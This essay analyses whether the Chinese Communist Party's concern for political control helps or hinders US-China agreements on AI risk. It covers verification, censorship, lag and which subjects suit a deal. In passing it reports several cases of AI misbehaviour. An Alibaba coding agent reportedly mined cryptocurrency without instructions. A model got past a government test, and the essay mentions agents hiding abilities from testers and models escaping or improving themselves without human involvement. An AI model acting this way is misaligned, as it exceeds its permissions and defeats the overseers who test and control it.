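China has, however, brought its political system into the wider relationship. The first of the eight points from Washington commits both countries to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Diao Daming of Renmin University told state radio that "respect" includes respect for each other's social system, path of development and core interests. The American fact sheet from May mentioned only "fairness and reciprocity", and the title of the September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship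 with China* (2026), also leaves out "respect". Beijing treats acceptance of the Party's rule as a condition of good relations in general, so Chinese negotiators may see no need to raise it again in talks on AI.

Dong would like the two governments to deal with disinformation together, starting with a few hours of consultation before either responds politically to a suspicious video. Each would also make its labels for AI-generated content readable in the other country. Both ideas could work without agreement on what people may say. Dong also wants each country to publish more of its authoritative records online for chatbots to draw on. This is more difficult, because China's authoritative record on Taiwan or Tiananmen is the Party's version, and researchers have found that training on state media makes a model's answers more favourable to Beijing.

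## Whether fear for political control helps or hinders agreement

Information control has not been on the agenda of the official talks, but the Party's fear of losing power may still affect what Chinese negotiators can accept. Some analysts think the Party's insistence on control gives it an unusually strong reason to keep AI under control, while others think it makes the Party a difficult partner. The effect depends largely on what the agreement would cover.

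### Why a controlling party might want an agreement

Elon Musk visited China before July 2023, when he described his talks there with senior leaders. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, they discussed a "digital superintelligence", meaning an AI smarter than any human at anything. Musk thought the leaders took seriously the possibility that such a system might push the Communist Party aside. He argued that China would be open to working on international rules because no government would want to lose power to a machine.

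Musk was relying on his own impression of private conversations, and he admitted to having "some vested interest in China". Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, doubted Musk's conclusion. Gallagher feared that even if the leaders took the warning seriously, they wouldn't slow down and Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control".

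Gallagher identified the weak step, since leaders who fear that AI may escape the Party's control can tighten control over Chinese developers without foreign help. But they can't regulate OpenAI or Anthropic. If an American model escaped and damaged Chinese networks, Beijing would have had no say in how the company trained or tested it. Short of sabotage, China could influence those decisions only through an agreement. Thorbecke makes a more cautious version of Musk's argument, writing that Xi's interest in maintaining order offers a "narrowing window" for talks about reducing the risks.

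The argument also assumes that the Party is united around a single fear. On a Center for Humane Technology podcast, Sheehan said the biggest American misconception was that Xi personally dictates China's AI policy. The state security minister left loss of control over AI off his list of dangers, and an industry ministry think tank ranked it below data leaks. Officials with other worries would have to help carry out any agreement.

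China may at least be well equipped to carry out an agreement. Through the filing system for chatbots, officials already know who the main developers are and can stop a launch. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, contrasts this formal system with the Trump administration's largely reactive approach. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, cite earlier research that found a similar contrast between Chinese licensing and American prohibitions. If the two countries agreed on a new test for dangerous abilities, the CAC could add it to the existing procedure.

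But the filing system doesn't cover models still in the laboratory, and the CAC has far more practice in checking what a chatbot says than in finding out whether an agent can break into a network or hide its abilities from testers. So the system would be more useful for an agreement about what companies may release than for one about what they may build.

MIRI bases its case on public statements by Chinese officials and scientists. It argues in its memo that, since 2017 or earlier, Beijing has regularly shown it is willing to work with other countries on governing AI. Besides Xi's Shanghai speech, MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that people ignore.

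Ding's remark is more useful to MIRI than most of its other quotations because he spoke for the government and described the race itself as the danger. However, he offered only to discuss rules within the United Nations and did not offer Washington a mutual slowdown. MIRI also cites China's 2017 national AI development plan, which was largely a strategy for building up the industry.

Governments often say reassuring things to foreigners, so documents written for Chinese readers are a better test of the Chinese government's views. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 American and Chinese documents in April 2024, including regulations, standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models, but excluded international declarations. They coded the texts line by line, graded how much the two countries agreed on each risk, and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk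 they tracked except privacy.

This is better evidence than MIRI's, but it is partly out of date because one of the main American documents, Joe Biden's executive order on AI, has since been repealed. The grades are also the researchers' own judgements, and similar wording can make the two countries seem to agree more than they do. The researchers cite TC260-003 as an example of agreement on transparency because it requires companies to disclose information about their models, but the same document introduced the content tests that begin with core socialist values.

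### Why the same fear might get in the way

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagreed in July 2025, arguing that the standards a model must meet before launch in China are "worlds away" from what Clark means by safety. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and described the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen named some but also promoted government-sponsored ones.

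No Western government could help China test for that kind of safety. Colville also points out that some Western safety researchers consider authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, an agreement should prevent part of what Beijing calls safety.

The objection is strong against a general promise to make AI "safe", but much weaker against an agreement that names a particular danger. Biden and Xi didn't need a common definition of *anquan* to agree that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Colville still thinks scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to seek talks on catastrophic risks.

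Checking whether the other side keeps its word is a more serious problem. Sun Chenghao writes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much transparency in the near term, and that verification and a lack of trust also make dialogue harder. Leading AI laboratories are becoming sensitive for similar reasons. Foreign inspectors in a Chinese laboratory might learn about its military customers, its supply of chips and the political instructions that shape its models. A government that fears foreign subversion and insists on digital sovereignty would find this especially hard to accept.

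American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either, particularly while they accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models. Qi Haotian suggests that the two countries might eventually take a smaller step on military AI by sharing some testing methods and safety information about their algorithms. This would let both sides keep their laboratories closed, but each would have to trust the other to use the methods honestly.

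Suspicion can also make a proposal fail before anyone discusses how to verify it. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that China worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving America's lead. Security officials used to looking for "hostile forces" can find support for this worry in Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came with a call for tighter chip controls.

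Western arguments about AI safety still reach Chinese readers, with some of the politics removed. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a nearly complete translation of another Amodei essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in the financial outlet Wall Street News. The translation left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat but kept the general warnings about authoritarian misuse. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

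It isn't clear whether censors or cautious editors made these cuts, but whoever did apparently saw no need to suppress the whole argument as foreign propaganda. The cuts may even help the argument spread in China, though they won't reassure officials who can read the original.

A sceptic could accept that the Chinese warnings are sincere and still expect little from them. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, holds both concerns. According to the blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. He later said that people shouldn't dull a spear because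 it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields.

The same post gives good reason to doubt that such warnings are meant only to impress foreigners. Most of the remarks it cites were in Chinese, and many came from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. The post acknowledges that some experts may speak out mainly to look far-sighted. But the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director Zhou Bowen wants safety to advance as fast as capability, also funds one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. This doesn't show whether such scientists could persuade the government to give up any growth.

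### The argument from lag

China might refuse to slow down even if its leaders had no fear for their own power, because it is behind. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, questioned whether Chinese developers had good enough systems yet to face the dangers that American companies were debating. In remarks that Thorbecke quotes from Reuters, Xu said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", but acknowledged the need for balance.

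Rapley describes a similar attitude in the government. Recursive self-improvement doesn't yet seem imminent in China, so the authorities say that Americans who fear their own systems are welcome to slow them down. Beijing doesn't intend to slow its own progress to prevent an American accident.

China is probably not too far behind to face these dangers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British government test in August 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Being several months behind can't protect China for much longer than that, and Chinese companies can learn from American accidents instead of rushing into similar ones.

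The argument is more convincing about incentives. A country that stops while it is behind will stay behind, and according to ChinaTechNews, China has long resisted bilateral negotiations with the United States on subjects where it sees itself as lagging. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that the balance between control and growth in Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, depending on how China sees its economy and its technology relative to others.

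If that pattern holds, China should become more willing to accept limits as it catches up. In a small early sign of this, a government adviser told ChinaTechNews that China may no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because its laboratories have released a series of impressive models since April. But a narrower gap gives Americans more reason to refuse limits, so the two governments may never feel secure enough to slow down at the same time.

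Apart from their lag, Chinese developers might see less urgency because they expect human-level AI to arrive slowly, leaving more time to negotiate. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to emerge gradually, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion driven by software.

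That expectation may be changing. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Chinese companies now seem to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. The post also reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If Chinese companies come close to that goal, officials will have to take a fast takeoff more seriously, whatever the gap with America.

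### Obstacles on the Western side

Thompson often hears Americans argue that their country must slow down but can't, because China won't. Many of them admit that they aren't experts on China. Sheehan agrees that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Sheehan is more sceptical of the claim, which he attributes to Bessent, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". On this view, China could use superintelligence to disable American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan says people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe. But even if it is wrong, an official who believes it can't accept any limit that China might secretly break. Trump has similarly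 said that "whoever wins AI wins".

American policy also changes with elections. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Trump administration has avoided the word "safety", so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder how long an American promise would last. But they also found continuity between Biden and Trump, who both restricted chip exports while remaining willing, to a limited extent, to negotiate with Beijing.

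The United States and China have struggled even to agree on what a useful meeting looks like. The 2024 talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to concentrate on technical questions while China preferred a broader discussion, according to ChinaTechNews. Before the September 2026 summit, American officials wanted a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. Some American officials are also wary of Track 2 talks, alleging that China sends spies to them.

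Seth Center, who helped lead the American side in Geneva, complains that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" doesn't suit a new and fast-changing subject. Political control probably explains part of this, since an official who departs from an approved text takes a personal risk. But political control could also help. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Party might be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI, the kind of body it uses to centralise decisions across several agencies. This would give the Americans a clearer idea of whom to negotiate with, though the new negotiators might be just as tightly scripted.

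### Which subjects suit an agreement

The Party's concern for control favours agreement on some subjects and works against it on others:

| Subject | Effect of political control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | For | The Party wants people it controls to make the decision |
| Misuse by terrorists | Mostly for | No state wants armed groups to have biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | For on criminals and runaway agents, against on state hacking | Beijing wants secure networks and secret intelligence work |
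| Incident reporting | Both ways | Beijing wants foreign warnings but dislikes admitting failures |
| Deepfakes | Mostly against | Governments disagree about which political claims are false |
| Limits on development | Mostly against | Limits need intrusive checks and could slow growth |

Nuclear command is the easiest area for agreement because keeping humans in control takes no power from either leader. Extending human control to other strategic weapons, as Sun wants, would be harder because the two governments would have to discuss systems they keep secret.

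Of the subjects on which the two governments have not yet agreed on anything concrete, terrorism is the most promising. Xiao Qian warns that AI could give small groups or even individuals biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. The Party wants a monopoly on force at least as much as any other government does.

The word "terrorism" would cause trouble, however, because Chinese test questions for chatbots have applied it to academic research and public art. Negotiators could avoid this problem by listing the weapons and the forbidden kinds of help instead of naming groups. They would still have to deal with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. China would probably resist a ban on such models, but it might accept testing them for dangerous biological knowledge before release.

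Both governments want protection from cybercriminals, but neither will give up its own hacking. The best place to start an agreement may be attacks that nobody ordered, because either government could mistake one for an act of war. A promise to help identify such attacks would require much less trust than a promise not to spy.

The two governments could use the new incident channel for this, but they would find it harder to report their own failures. Chinese officials instructed to keep ordinary problems from becoming political will hesitate to tell Washington that a Chinese model has escaped. Thorbecke points out that the channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and would like companies and researchers to exchange information directly. Political control is an obstacle there too. Colville warns that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain what Chinese companies and scientists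 can do on their own.

Deepfakes are the clearest case of a shared fear that doesn't lead to a shared policy. Chinese officials and many Western ones worry about them intensely, but a joint promise to remove "political rumours" could oblige a democracy to help suppress accurate reports about China. Agreeing on fraud and faked recordings of leaders would be easier, because investigators can often tell whether a recording is genuine without deciding whose politics are right.

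Limits on development have the weakest prospects, even though they would address loss of control most directly. OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks a deal between Trump and Xi would be easy, "like a one-page document". A page might be enough to state the promise, but the rules for checking it would need more detail. The most plausible limit is a narrow ban on letting models improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has told state media that nobody should allow this. Such a ban would keep people in charge without stopping all progress, so it would suit the Party better than a general slowdown.

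Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University doubts that the two governments will soon get beyond a statement of principles and perhaps some exchange of information. He told ChinaTechNews that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis."
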